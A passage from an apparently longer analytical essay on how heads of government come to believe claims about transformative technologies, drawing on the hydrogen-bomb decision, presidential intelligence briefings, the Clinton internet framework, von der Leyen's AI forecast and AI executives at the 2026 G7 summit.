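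In August 1949 the Soviet Union tested its first atomic bomb. Some American scientists, led by Edward Teller, wanted to respond with a hydrogen bomb, which would use a fission explosion to fuse light atoms and could be hundreds of times more powerful. That October the government's senior committee of atomic scientists, chaired by Oppenheimer, unanimously advised against a crash programme to build one. Six members, including Oppenheimer and Conant, warned that such a bomb might become a weapon of genocide. On 31 January 1950 Truman met three advisers for about seven minutes and asked whether the Russians could build a hydrogen bomb. When they told him yes, he said the United States had no choice. He announced the same day that work on the bomb would go ahead.

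The incentive account fits this decision better than any other decision in the atomic record. Truman disliked nuclear weapons and had expert advice that would have let him refuse, but he went ahead because a rival might do the same. Conant was an adviser whose support had helped start the atomic project in 1941, but his standing didn't help when he argued for restraint.

But Truman may have followed the advisers he trusted on foreign policy. Two of the three men in the room, Secretary of State Dean Acheson and Defense Secretary Louis Johnson, supported going ahead, as did the military. The scientists disagreed among themselves, and those opposed objected mainly on moral and strategic grounds. A president can reasonably think that physicists have no special authority on such questions.

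Truman also went ahead on technical evidence that was in some ways no better than Roosevelt's in 1939. Nobody knew how to make a hydrogen bomb in January 1950, and Teller and the mathematician Stanislaw Ulam did not find a workable design until 1951. In 1939, an uncertain proposal from physicists had received $6,000 in funding. Hiroshima then showed that physicists could turn such a proposal into a working weapon, so by 1950 a president had good reason to take their next one more seriously, even before they knew how to carry it out.

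### How the bomb differs from AI

Because governments kept the bomb secret, a handful of people controlled what each leader heard. Briggs could delay the American effort by locking up a few reports, and Bohr could not take his case to the newspapers. Researchers who worry about AI can publish their warnings, and a leader whose adviser dismisses them can easily find others who don't. AI companies keep secrets about their newest systems, but no single official could keep the whole subject from a president. A leader today is more likely to hear from too many messengers who disagree than from too few.

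The bomb also had a physical threshold, the critical mass, that scientists could calculate. Frisch and Peierls got it wrong, but other physicists could check their calculation, and the British and American committees reached broadly similar conclusions. MAUD's estimates turned sceptics such as Conant into supporters. No comparable calculation can show how much computing power or data would produce AGI, so an adviser who doubts that transformative AI is coming has no such figure to check.

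Finally, the people who brought the government the idea of the bomb were mostly refugees and university scientists, who had little to gain financially if Roosevelt believed them. Westinghouse and Standard Oil were on the list of contractors that Bush sent Roosevelt in March 1942, but they had not proposed the bomb, and the government was their only possible customer. An AI company stands to gain financially if it is believed, so a president has a reason to discount its warnings and promises that Roosevelt did not have when he listened to Bush.

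## Do leaders believe intelligence reports or what they see for themselves?

Leaders who hear too many conflicting claims can ask their intelligence services to sort through them. Intelligence analysts have access to secret information, and they have no product to sell. But leaders also meet foreign rulers, watch films and try chatbots, and those experiences can affect them more than a report that took experts months to write.

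### The President's Daily Brief

The best-known intelligence briefing is the President's Daily Brief, a top-secret summary of world affairs that American intelligence officers deliver to the White House every working day. *The US President's daily dose of intelligence*, by former CIA officer David Priess in Engelsberg Ideas, traces its history. Harry Truman and Dwight Eisenhower also received daily compilations, but these were not tailored to them. In June 1961, John F. Kennedy's military aide told two CIA officers that the existing reports had too much jargon and too little of what the president needed. He wanted one short document, in conversational English, that Kennedy could fold into a suit pocket. The officers produced a trial version overnight.

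The White House refused to let Lyndon Johnson, then vice president, see Kennedy's intelligence briefing. After he became president, the CIA changed its format and name so that his advisers could tell him it was his own.

Every president since has changed the format, the list of readers or both. At one point Richard Nixon shared the brief only with Henry Kissinger. By the end of Barack Obama's presidency, more than 50 people received one of three versions, but only Obama and ten others received the fullest one. Priess concludes that the president's own style affects how the brief is delivered more than anything else.

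CIA officers write much of the analysis in the President's Daily Brief, according to The Cipher Brief, and other agencies contribute. The Office of the Director of National Intelligence, which coordinates the 18 US intelligence agencies, is in charge of the final document. In 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the director, moved the work of assembling it from CIA headquarters to her own office. For a finding about AI to reach the president this way, an analyst would have to choose to write about it, editors would have to keep it in, and the president would have to give it a few minutes that could otherwise go to wars and other crises.

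A president can also miss a finding that is in the brief. In 2020 several news organisations reported that the brief had included warnings that a Russian intelligence unit had placed bounties on American troops. The White House said nobody had orally briefed Donald Trump on the threat. Both could be true, because Trump reportedly seldom read the whole brief and relied on officials who spoke to him every few days, according to PolitiFact. John Bolton, his former national security adviser, wrote that Trump talked for longer than the briefers in most of these sessions, often about other subjects.

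### Trump's briefings since 2025

Trump was the first president since Truman's time to take office without having served in the armed forces or any branch of government, according to *Getting to Know the President*, the CIA's own history of presidential briefings. He said he did not often read, and like Nixon he doubted that intelligence officers were competent. During his first term, officials cut his intelligence brief to a one-page outline and presented it aloud about twice a week, The Daily Beast reported.

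Trump took intelligence briefings less often after he returned to office. He had taken 14 by May 2025, compared with 55 over a similar period in his first term, 90 for Joe Biden and 63 for Barack Obama, according to NBC News figures in International Business Times' *Trump Has Taken Fewer Briefings Than Biden and Obama*. Politico counted 12 for Trump by early May. Biden's figure is less certain, because 90 briefings in about four months is roughly five a week, while Politico put his average over his whole presidency at two a week. Either Biden's briefings became much rarer later or the two outlets were counting different things.

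These counts cover only the sessions at which an officer presented the brief. Obama could read his alone on a tablet, and any president can phone the head of the CIA. So the counts show that Trump spent little time with the formal brief, but not how much intelligence he received.

NBC also reported that Gabbard was considering a version that looked like a Fox News broadcast, which her office denied. But during the 2026 war with Iran, military officials did make daily videos for the president. Each ran about two minutes and showed the most successful American strikes of the previous 48 hours, which one official described as "stuff blowing up", according to the NBC report quoted in Mediaite's *Trump Gets Daily Video War Briefings of ‘Stuff Blowing Up’*. Trump also heard about the war from his military and intelligence advisers, foreign leaders and the news.

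Some officials feared that the videos gave Trump too rosy a picture of the Iran war. He learned from the media that an Iranian strike had damaged five American refuelling planes in Saudi Arabia, according to Particle.news' *Trump Is Shown Daily Two-Minute Iran War Highlights*. The White House rejected the claim that he was getting a narrow view. But if the reports are right, officials who wanted to hold the president's attention ended up choosing good news for him. They could easily do the same with AI by showing him only the demonstrations that worked.

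Trump's administration has also reduced the number of advisers who see the brief, partly because details leaked during his first term, five people told CNN's Lillis, Atwood and Cohen. Kennedy tried limiting his brief to a very short list of readers, but he dropped the restriction after six months because he kept questioning his secretaries of state and defence about reports they had never seen.

Even if Trump read every page of his intelligence reports, he might get a partial picture, because analysts may be holding back. *Exclusive-US intelligence sharing has fractured under Trump, officials say* (Banco and Landay, 2026) quotes current and former officials who said that some analysts avoid writing anything that conflicts with the White House's views because they fear retaliation. The officials did not say which subjects the analysts were avoiding. The CIA has also stopped co-writing the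 assessments in which the National Intelligence Council, a group within the director's office, combines the views of all the agencies. A CIA spokesperson said the agency still participates fully in the council's work and the daily brief, and one official said that Jay Clayton, who became director in August 2026, values the council more than Gabbard did. Most of the critics are anonymous or have left the government, and at least one says Trump's White House fired her.

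### Reagan, Chamberlain and the men they met

Presidents who took their briefings more seriously than Trump did have also trusted their own impressions over the briefings. Yarhi-Milo studied how leaders and intelligence agencies judge an adversary's intentions. Her selective attention thesis is that they look at different things. Many theorists instead assume that both look for evidence that is hard to fake, either changes in the adversary's armed forces or actions such as leaving an occupied country.

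According to the thesis, leaders notice evidence that fits their expectations and their theories of how states behave. They also give extra weight to information that is vivid, meaning concrete, personal and emotionally involving, such as their impression of a rival they have met in person. Intelligence agencies rely on what they have spent years learning to measure, usually the adversary's weapons.

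Yarhi-Milo tested this on Jimmy Carter's view of the Soviet Union, Ronald Reagan's view of it in his second term, and the British government's view of Nazi Germany between 1934 and 1939. She used interviews and more than 30,000 archival documents and intelligence reports. In each case she checked whether beliefs changed when each theory predicted they would, and whether the people involved gave the reasons it predicted. She then compared the leaders' reasoning with the agencies' official estimates.

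Reagan met the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev at four summits between 1985 and 1988. He wrote that their chemistry had produced "something very close to a friendship", and he repeatedly cited his impressions of Gorbachev as a reason to believe that Soviet aims had changed. He was also impressed that the Soviet Union began letting people leave after he had privately given Gorbachev their names. By mid-1988 he thought the Cold War was over. American intelligence agencies were counting missiles and judged Gorbachev's concessions to be tactical, and they did not revise their view of Soviet aims until mid-1989.

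Neville Chamberlain used the same method with Adolf Hitler. After meeting him in September 1938, the British prime minister wrote to his sister that Hitler seemed "a man who could be relied upon when he had given his word". Some of his ministers pointed to the promises Hitler had already broken. That winter, intelligence reports indicated that Hitler was thinking of attacking the West, but Chamberlain preferred the reassurances of his ambassador in Berlin. He changed his mind only in March 1939, when Hitler broke his personal promise and occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia.

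Yarhi-Milo's cases suggest that a vivid impression is no guide to the truth, though she does not try to establish who judged the adversary correctly. Trusting their own impressions served Reagan well but Chamberlain terribly. Counting weapons could also mislead, as when the British chiefs of staff estimated in April 1938 that Germany would not be ready for war before January 1942. War began in September 1939.

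Leaders' confidence in their impressions can also affect the people who brief them. Stansfield Turner, Carter's intelligence chief, recalled that when Carter disagreed with him about the Soviet leader Leonid Brezhnev, he had to acknowledge that Carter had met Brezhnev and he had not. An official who has never met the head of an AI company may feel the same when briefing a president who has just had dinner with that person.

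The evidence for vividness is weaker than the stories suggest, because vivid and costly signals often arrived together. While Reagan was getting to know Gorbachev, the Soviet Union also accepted a treaty that required it to give up more missiles than the United States, and it began to leave Afghanistan. Reagan's defence secretary, Caspar Weinberger, saw the same concessions and never changed his mind. He had met Gorbachev less often, which fits the thesis, but he was also already more hostile to the Soviet Union, which would support the conviction account. In Britain, the Foreign Office was responsible for judging Germany's political aims, so the chiefs of staff may have counted weapons because that was their job.

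The thesis is about people's intentions rather than how a technology will develop, so applying it to AI takes some guesswork. Intelligence agencies would probably concentrate on what they can count, such as a rival's chips and data centres, while a president would be more likely to remember hearing a machine imitate his voice.

### What each department tells the leader

The political scientist Robert Schub examined another way reports are filtered before they reach a leader. He collected 5,404 statements and memoranda from 176 American officials to presidents from Eisenhower to Carter, made during 61 crises in which the United States considered using force. Schub sorted 475 passages by hand, based on whether they concerned an adversary's military strength or its politics, and trained a program to sort the rest. In tests on the hand-sorted passages, the program matched his sorting 88% of the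 time.

He measured uncertainty by counting words such as "possibility" and "unpredictable" from a list of 96:

uncertainty score = uncertain words ÷ all words

State Department officials talked more about politics than other advisers and sounded slightly less sure of themselves, with an average uncertainty score of 5.6% compared with 5.0% for everyone else. Before American troops landed in the Dominican Republic in 1965, defence officials were certain that two divisions or fewer could stabilise the island. The diplomats, who were watching the country's rival factions, warned that they did not know which side troops outside the capital would take, and their uncertainty score was 7.8%.

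Schub thinks the diplomats sounded less certain mainly because politics is harder to observe than tanks. He found little sign that they were more peaceable. State and the Pentagon's civilians took much the same position in nearly half of the crises, while the Pentagon was more aggressive in 30% and State in 25%. This contradicts a well-known theory, associated with the political scientist Graham Allison, that officials recommend whatever suits their department.

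A president may not notice a difference of six words in a thousand. The difference in subject matter is more important, because a president who leaves out a department loses what only its staff know. George W. Bush kept the State Department at a distance before invading Iraq, and he was surprised when Iraqis did not cheer. With AI, defence officials might tell a president what a model could do in a war, while labour officials would know more about which jobs it might replace. If he hears only from the defence officials, he may come to think of AI as a weapon even if nobody argued for that view.

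Schub's results also depend on advisers being able to speak freely, which he doubts they can do under a dictator who executes them. Even elected leaders have reasons to limit what their officials can tell them. According to Columbia's China and the World Program, Tyler Jost's *Bureaucracies at War* (2024) argues that the institutions that inform leaders best also give officials the power to punish those leaders. Some leaders therefore accept worse information in return for political safety. The analysts whom Banco and Landay describe risk only their careers, but that may be enough to keep them quiet.

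### Films, a novel and a history book

Several American presidents are said to have changed policy after seeing a film or reading a book. In the best-known case, Reagan watched *WarGames*, in which a teenager breaks into a military computer and almost starts a nuclear war. A few days later he interrupted a White House meeting to describe the plot and asked General John Vessey, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, whether it could really happen. Vessey came back a week later and told him that the problem was much worse than he thought. The other cases follow the same pattern, and in all of them officials were already working on the subject:

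| Leader and work | When he saw or read it | Decision | Delay | Who tells the story | Work already under way |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reagan, *WarGames* | June 1983 | Computer security directive, September 1984 | 15 months | The journalist Fred Kaplan, in 2016 | The National Security Agency had opened a computer security centre in 1981 |
| Reagan, *The Day After* | October 1983 | Treaty abolishing intermediate-range missiles, December 1987 | Just over 4 years | Reagan, in his diary, though only for his reaction | Reagan had proposed abolishing them in 1981 |
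| Clinton, *The Cobra Event* | About early 1998 | Directives on terrorism and biodefence, May 1998 | A few months | Reporters at the *New York Times* | Clinton had signed a counter-terrorism directive in 1995 |
| George W. Bush, *The Great Influenza* | Summer 2005 | Pandemic strategy, November 2005 | About 3 months | Frances Townsend, his homeland security adviser | The health department had published a draft plan in 2004 |
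| Biden, *Mission: Impossible – Dead Reckoning* | Summer or autumn 2023 | Executive order on AI, October 2023 | Under 4 months | Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff | The White House had said in July that it was drafting an order |

The link between what a leader saw and what he did is weakest for *The Day After*, a television film about a nuclear attack on Kansas. Reagan's diary entry from the time, which says the film left him "greatly depressed", is good evidence of how he felt. But he had disliked nuclear weapons for years, and he met Gorbachev three times in the four years between the film and the INF Treaty.

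Biden's staff were drafting his 2023 executive order on AI within days of the release of *Mission: Impossible*, so the film can't have caused it. Bruce Reed, his deputy chief of staff, said only that the film, whose villain is a rogue AI, gave Biden more to worry about. Aides had also shown Biden fake pictures of himself and his dog, and software that could copy a voice from a few seconds of recording.

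Bush and Clinton may have been moved more by what they read. Bush finished John Barry's history of the 1918 influenza pandemic and told Townsend that the country needed a plan. He then asked Congress for $7.1 billion, and it provided $3.8 billion that December. But a deadly strain of bird flu was also spreading in Asia, and Hurricane Katrina had just shown how much it can hurt a president to seem unprepared for a disaster. Clinton read Richard Preston's novel about a terrorist who releases an engineered virus in New York, and asked officials whether such an attack was plausible. He was also influenced by a meeting with a group of scientists who took the danger seriously.

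The stories that survive are also a biased sample. Reagan watched hundreds of films as president, and nobody records the ones that led to nothing. Aides like to tell stories in which a president reads a thick book and understands an issue better than his officials, and journalists like to print them.

A film should hardly change a leader's estimate of a danger. A studio is about as likely to make a thriller about hackers whether or not real hackers can get into military computers, so the film is very weak evidence that they can. *WarGames* was a partial exception, because its writers had consulted Willis Ware, a computer scientist at RAND who had been warning about networked computers since 1967. Reagan asked Vessey about the danger rather than relying on the film, and Vessey's answer was much better evidence.

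The films and books therefore seem to have worked mainly by getting a president to ask a question. Experts had been warning about hackers for sixteen years, but officials treat a problem differently once the president is waiting for an answer about it. It also helped that officials already had plans he could enlarge, just as American cities found it easier to improve an existing letter than to send a new one. This partly supports the evidence account, since evidence did settle the matter, but only after something else had made the president curious.

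### Reports, tests and chatbots

Rishi Sunak provided the clearest case of a leader using intelligence on AI in public. In October 2023, a week before his summit on AI safety, he published an analysis of AI's risks that included an assessment by Britain's intelligence services. In a speech that day, he relied on it to warn that AI could make it easier to build chemical or biological weapons. He also said that people need not lose sleep over the most extreme risk, that humanity might lose control of AI. But Sunak had announced the summit in June, so the assessment may have given him reasons for a belief he already held.

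American intelligence agencies judged in their annual threat assessment of March 2025 that China almost certainly had a national strategy to displace the United States as the world's most influential AI power by 2030. A president can accept that judgment without believing that AI will be transformative, because a rival may be spending heavily on a technology that disappoints. Any coverage of AI in the President's Daily Brief will probably stay secret for decades.

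Governments have also created bodies to test AI models, so they depend less on what companies choose to show them. The UK AI Security Institute tests the most capable models for dangerous abilities such as hacking. It began in 2023 as a taskforce whose chairman, the investor Ian Hogarth, reported directly to the prime minister and the technology secretary. It later became part of the technology department, so its findings now normally pass through officials and a minister before reaching the prime minister.

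The American equivalent, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, is further from the country's leader, inside an agency of the Commerce Department. When it published tests of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek in September 2025, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick presented the results as proof that American AI was ahead and that relying on foreign AI was dangerous. The tests did find that DeepSeek's models were weaker and less secure than American ones. But a president who heard only Lutnick's summary would have learned about a race with China and very little about the risks of American models.

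The *International AI Safety Report*, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, is AI's closest equivalent to the scientific assessments on climate change. Some thirty countries backed it after Sunak's summit, and its first full edition came out in January 2025, shortly before the next leaders' summit in Paris. The timing brought it to the attention of delegations, but a government can sponsor a long report that its leader never reads. Leaders seem to cite it rarely in their speeches. It also describes where experts disagree, which makes it a more honest account than a film but much harder to remember.

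Leaders can skip all these intermediaries by using AI themselves. Ulf Kristersson told a Swedish business newspaper in August 2025 that he used ChatGPT and the French chatbot Le Chat to ask what others had done and whether he should think the complete opposite. Critics objected that nobody had voted for ChatGPT, and his spokesman said he did not give it sensitive information. Kristersson described how he used AI in his work but drew no conclusion about where the technology was going.

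Everyday use can teach a leader what a chatbot does well, but it reveals little about whether the chatbot could help with hacking or biological weapons, since companies try to block such requests in their public products. One advantage of everyday use over a company's demonstration is that the leader chooses the questions. A prime minister who gave each year's best model the same hard problem from her own work could see how fast the answers were improving.

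## Do industry figures decide what leaders believe? The internet and AI

According to the industry account, leaders get their beliefs about AI from the people who run AI companies. These people know the most about what the companies plan to release next year, which a prime minister can't learn by trying a public chatbot. They also want governments to buy their products and regulate them lightly. To test this account, an outsider has to find out where a leader's belief came from. That is a separate question from whether the belief was wrong, and it is usually difficult to answer.

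### How access could turn into belief

An AI executive can get a meeting with a leader because the executive knows about systems nobody outside the company has seen. *Campaign Contributions and Access to Congressional Offices*, a study of foreign lobbying, treats access as an exchange in which legislators give their limited time mostly to people who bring electoral support or useful information. A large AI company can offer both.

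In the meeting, the executive can choose what to compare AI with. A leader who thinks of AI as a race will want to hurry, one who thinks of it as a boom will want to remove obstacles for investors, and one who thinks of it as a danger may want limits. AI executives have used all of these comparisons. In May 2023 the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic signed a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. Three years later the same men were urging democracies to stay ahead of authoritarian states. A leader who can't judge the technology can still reason from a comparison, so whoever supplies it may have a lot of influence.

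The best evidence on who gets meetings is Kalla and Broockman's field experiment in *Campaign Contributions Facilitate Access to Congressional Officials*. In summer 2013, CREDO Action, a liberal campaign group that wanted Congress to ban a chemical, emailed the offices of 191 members of the House of Representatives, all from one party, and asked each office to meet about a dozen local supporters. All the supporters had donated to political campaigns. The emails to 64 randomly chosen offices called them donors, while the emails to the other 127 called them constituents but were otherwise identical.

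| Most senior person who met the group | Offices told "donors" | Offices told "constituents" |
|---|---|---|
| Member of Congress or chief of staff | 12.5% | 2.4% |
| Anyone senior, including the two above | 18.8% | 5.5% |
| Anyone at all | 51.6% | 56.7% |

The donors met more important people, though they did not get more meetings. The numbers behind the top row are small, eight offices against three, but a gap that large would arise by chance less than one time in a hundred. The email didn't say the supporters had given money to that particular politician. Kalla and Broockman think large donors, who often know the politician personally, probably get at least as much special treatment.

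In *Do political donors have greater access to government officials?*, Jenkins, Landgrave and Martinez sent freedom-of-information requests to municipalities in five American states and found no advantage for donors. But officials are legally required to answer those requests, while politicians can choose whom to meet.

Neither experiment shows that access changes minds. Only nine of the 191 legislators signed up to CREDO's bill during the study, with equal proportions in each group. Kalla and Broockman say this reveals little about the effect on legislation. A photograph of a president with a chief executive is even weaker evidence of influence, since the two may have agreed before they met.

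### Clinton, Gore and the internet

The internet is a useful comparison because enough time has passed to see which of the government's assumptions were right. Al Gore took an interest in computer networks before much of an internet industry existed to lobby him. As a senator he sponsored the High-Performance Computing Act of 1991, which put federal money into supercomputers and a fast research network. In December 1992, as vice president-elect, he told an economic conference that new high-capacity networks "ought to be built by the federal government" and then passed to private industry.

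In a policy released less than five years later, he and Bill Clinton said the private sector should lead. The Wilson Quarterly's *Present at the Creation* calls this an extraordinary turnabout and attributes it to their discovery that the internet was far bigger than they had imagined, not to a shift in their politics.

Ira Magaziner, a former business consultant who had helped design Clinton's failed health-care plan, wrote the new policy. In 1994 Clinton asked him to find ways to keep the economy growing. The internet was not on his original list, Magaziner (2000) recalled in *Keynote Address, October 23, 1999*. When he told colleagues that it would drive the world economy for the next couple of decades, everyone around the table laughed. He said they also laughed at each of his later forecasts, all of which turned out to be too low. Clinton took him seriously and put him in charge of a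 group of about 18 agencies to write a strategy. This is Magaziner's own account, and it reflects well on him.

Companies had many chances to influence the strategy. A law firm's newsletter, *Administration Calls For No New Tax Or Regulation Of Internet* (1997), noted that the strategy reflected input from numerous businesses and trade associations. Clinton launched it on 1 July 1997 before an audience of mostly American computer executives, according to RFE/RL (1997). But Magaziner also posted 18 drafts online. He told Harris, in *Ira Magaziner*, that he had adopted 50 to 70 suggestions from the public, and that many useful comments came from small businesses and internet users he would never have met in Washington.

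The White House called the result *A Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*. It asked governments to avoid new taxes, tariffs and unnecessary rules, to let industry regulate itself where possible, and not to assume that laws written for telephones and television would fit the internet. Clinton directed his agencies to follow the same principles (Weekly Compilation of Presidential Documents, 1997).

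Magaziner did not say which company had suggested what, so the origins in this table are judgments from the timing and from who stood to gain:

| Premise | Likeliest origin | How it looks now |
|---|---|---|
| Private companies will build and run the internet better than governments | The administration itself, perhaps as early as 1993 | Mostly right. Private money built the networks, and a private non-profit, ICANN, still coordinates web addresses |
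| Goods and services delivered online should be free of tariffs | Clinton's support for free trade | Durable. In 1998 members of the World Trade Organization agreed not to charge such duties, and they renewed the agreement for decades |
| Competition will be too strong for regulators to be needed | Magaziner's economic reasoning, which suited the companies | Wrong in places. American judges ruled in 2024 and 2025 that Google had illegal monopolies in search and advertising technology |
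| Companies will protect privacy because customers insist on it | Closest to the industry's own case | Wrong. In 2000 the Federal Trade Commission found that only a fifth of sampled sites met basic standards, and it asked Congress for a law |

The date in the top row comes from an official who worked on Gore's programme to modernise government. He recalled on the website of the IBM Center for The Business of Government that the administration had agreed by the summer of 1993 that it should neither own nor regulate the internet. If he remembered correctly, the administration made the main decision before Magaziner consulted anybody. But the promise was also easier to make in 1993, when hardly anyone bought or sold anything online.

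The best evidence for the industry account is the premise that companies would protect privacy on their own. In *The Framework for Global Electronic Commerce*, a 1997 interview, Magaziner argued that people would not do business online unless they felt their privacy was safe, so companies had "the same incentive that government would have" to protect it. In practice, people could not see what happened to their data, and they used the sites anyway. Magaziner also argued that a privacy law would be hard to enforce, because about 20,000 websites were appearing every week and one that broke the law could move its server from the Seychelles to Bermuda.

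Magaziner thought waiting was the safer choice, because the government could pass a law if self-regulation failed, whereas a bad law would be hard to correct. But his framework urged countries to rule out internet tariffs quickly, before "vested interests form to protect those tariffs". He didn't apply the same reasoning to personal data. Companies that made their money from personal data soon became some of the richest in the world, and Congress had still not passed a general privacy law by 2025.

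None of this proves that industry captured Clinton. Magaziner wanted the government to guarantee health care for everyone, so he did not oppose regulation in general. Clinton had campaigned on economic growth and had already fought his own party over a trade agreement with Mexico and Canada. The companies wanted what Clinton was inclined to do anyway, which fits both the conviction account and the industry account.

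Clinton also believed the large claims about the internet. In the White House's *Text of the President's Message to Internet Users* (1997), he introduced the framework by recalling the steam engine and electricity. He concluded that government should mostly avoid interfering, so a leader can believe a technology will be transformative without wanting to control it.

Angela Merkel came to the subject much later. In June 2013, after more than seven years as German chancellor, she told reporters in Berlin that the internet was new territory for all of us, and many Germans mocked her for it. She was answering a question about American surveillance and may have meant only that the law had not caught up, which was true. She had a physics degree and a doctorate in quantum chemistry, so a lack of scientific training doesn't explain the remark. By then American companies dominated web search and social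 media in Germany. A leader who takes up a technology late may escape the industry's early enthusiasm, but she has to deal with companies that are already powerful.

### Ursula von der Leyen's forecast

Outsiders rarely see the sources behind a sentence in a leader's speech, but they did in the case of Ursula von der Leyen, president of the European Commission, which proposes the European Union's laws. She is the closest thing the EU has to a chief executive, though she is not a head of state or government.

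At the Annual EU Budget Conference on 20 May 2025, von der Leyen said that when the EU negotiated its current budget, "we thought AI would only approach human reasoning around 2050". She added, "Now we expect this to happen already next year" (von der Leyen, 2025, *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Annual EU Budget Conference*). She was arguing that the EU, which commits 90% of its budget in advance, should keep more money free for surprises, and her examples included AI, floods and heatwaves.

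She had been more careful three months earlier, when she said in the *Speech by President von der Leyen at the Artificial Intelligence Action Summit* in Paris that "some expect" models to approach human reasoning within a year. By May, the Commission was presenting this forecast as its own.

The Irish Council for Civil Liberties, a campaign group, asked the Commission for its evidence. After a lengthy process, the Commission supplied statements by three chief executives, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Sam Altman of OpenAI, according to *Ursula von der Leyen urged to retract AI comments on superintelligence* (Combs, 2025). In November, more than 70 scientists signed a letter asking von der Leyen to withdraw the claim. Within days it had over 200 signatories, according to *AI Hype Is Steering EU Policy Off Course* (Shrishak and Birhane, 2025). In the letter, which *AI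 a velká očekávání (4)* (2025) reproduces, the signatories dismissed the executives' words as "marketing statements driven by profit-motive and ideology" and asked her to seek impartial scientific evidence instead.

The Commission replied that it was not predicting human-level AI for the next year. A spokesperson said only that progress was faster than older forecasts suggested and that planning should stay flexible, according to RTÉ's *Scientists call on EU Commission President to withdraw AI comment*. The Commission was retreating from the earlier "we expect", and the vagueness of "approach human reasoning" made that possible.

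The disclosure is unusually good evidence for the industry account, but it only shows which statements officials produced to support the sentence. It does not show who persuaded von der Leyen or whether she believed what the sentence said. A speechwriter may have gone looking for a striking example. Still, if officials had relied on an independent assessment, such as the *International AI Safety Report*, they would presumably have cited it.

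Shrishak and Birhane think the executives' language has affected policy as well as speeches. They point to the Commission's plan for AI investment, which expects the next generation of models to bring a leap "towards Artificial General Intelligence". They also object to its "AI first" policy, under which organisations should consider AI whenever they make a strategic decision. These effects are real but modest. The Commission also had its own reasons to spend money on AI, such as its fear of depending on American companies.

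### Altman's tour and the lunch at Évian

Altman has probably met more leaders than any other AI executive. In May and June 2023, six months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, he toured capitals on several continents and met Emmanuel Macron of France, Pedro Sánchez of Spain, Narendra Modi of India and Yoon Suk Yeol of South Korea, among others. Curzon reports in *Digital Leaders Urge Action Against “Risk of Extinction From AI”* that he was due to see von der Leyen the week the extinction statement came out. Curzon also quotes the technology writer Jürgen Geuter, who said that if the signatories were serious they would stop building and selling these systems.

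During the tour, Altman asked governments to supervise the most powerful future systems, perhaps through an international agency. He also worried about the EU's draft AI law, and in London he said that OpenAI might leave Europe if it couldn't comply. He took the threat back two days later. That June, *Time* reported that OpenAI had already lobbied the EU to soften the draft. A person can sincerely hold both positions, though together they would put the heaviest rules on products that nobody was selling yet.

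The leaders Altman met ended up disagreeing with one another. Rishi Sunak, who met him that May along with the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind, later hosted a summit on AI safety. Macron complained in December that Europe was regulating AI faster than its competitors. Mistral, a French AI company founded that spring, was fighting the same rules, so Macron may have cared more about Mistral than about anything Altman had told him.

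In June 2026 the executives could meet several leaders at once instead of travelling from capital to capital. Macron had invited them to the summit of the G7, a group of seven large democracies, in Évian, France. Kirton (2026), in *G7 Leaders–CEOs Cooperative AI Governance*, counts this as only the second time in the group's 52 years that its leaders had met businesspeople in a formal summit session. The first was in 2011, also in France, when Nicolas Sarkozy invited the heads of internet companies.

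At the working lunch, Donald Trump sat between Altman and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind, and Macron sat between Amodei and Marc Benioff of the software company Salesforce. The heads of smaller AI companies, including Mistral and Canada's Cohere, also came. The official theme was "Ensuring a safe, rapid and effective deployment of artificial intelligence", according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google Executives Plan to Attend G7 Summit* (2026) reported that leaders had said they wanted to learn about the latest technology and its threats.

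The lunch was closed to the press, but Axios' *New global order* confirmed some of what the guests said. Altman told the leaders, "Do not cede your responsibilities to AI labs like mine." He proposed an international forum that would set testing standards accepted around the world and give impartial advice on what AI could do. Hassabis also wanted a standards body, but one led by the United States, working with other democracies. Amodei urged the leaders to "resist the temptation to splinter", but did not propose a forum or standards body in the remarks Axios reported.

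These differences matter, since a French president might join Altman's forum more readily than a body run from Washington. But all three executives agreed that democracies should work together to keep their lead in AI. Hassabis said that people would look back on this time as "the foothills of the singularity", meaning the start of a period when AI changes everything. None of the three executives' reported remarks suggested that the technology might disappoint, so a leader would have needed other sources to judge whether to believe him.

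Six weeks later, Amodei and more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies, including the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta, signed a statement asking the American government to help build tools for slowing AI development if that ever became necessary, according to Fortune (2026). The request is compatible with wanting democracies to lead, but a president who remembered only the lunch might not have guessed that many of the people building the technology wanted a way to slow it down.

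Axios seems to have exaggerated when it concluded from the seating that AI companies had become the equivalent of nation-states, because Altman said at the same lunch that American law would govern his company. Axios also reported that Altman repeatedly heard in private meetings at the summit that countries wanted AI companies to be dependable partners. Those leaders already thought they needed his products, whatever they believed about the singularity, so the incentive account may explain their behaviour better than any persuasion at the lunch.

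### Were the executives right?

People with a financial motive to exaggerate can still be right, although the letter to von der Leyen treated that motive as a reason to disregard the forecast. Some of what AI executives said in 2025 can now be checked.

In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. The general public and superforecasters (people with the best records at predicting world events) underestimated AI progress most. AI experts underestimated it less. Company leaders were mostly a little too optimistic. As a rule of thumb, Todd suggests that what they said would happen in six months usually happened in six to eighteen.

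Forecasts about mathematics were the furthest off. In a December 2024 survey of more than 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a famous open problem, of the kind that carries a $1 million Millennium Prize, in about 2054. OpenAI announced in September 2026 that AI had solved one, and by October AI had solved hundreds of other important open problems. Todd had expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics questions, by the end of 2026, which was higher than most forecasts. Models had reached 94% by September.

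The scientists who wrote to von der Leyen were right that she should have had better sources, but her statement has held up better than their objection. In mathematics, AI did more than approach human reasoning in 2026. If she had relied on AI researchers' median forecast for mathematics, as a cautious official might have advised, she would probably have been wrong by almost thirty years.

AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) gives the executives much worse marks. It grades forecasts strictly by their deadlines. By August 2026, only one of the five it had settled had come true. The failed forecasts included Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. But five forecasts is a very small sample, and the site picks the loudest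 predictions, which are likely to be the boldest.

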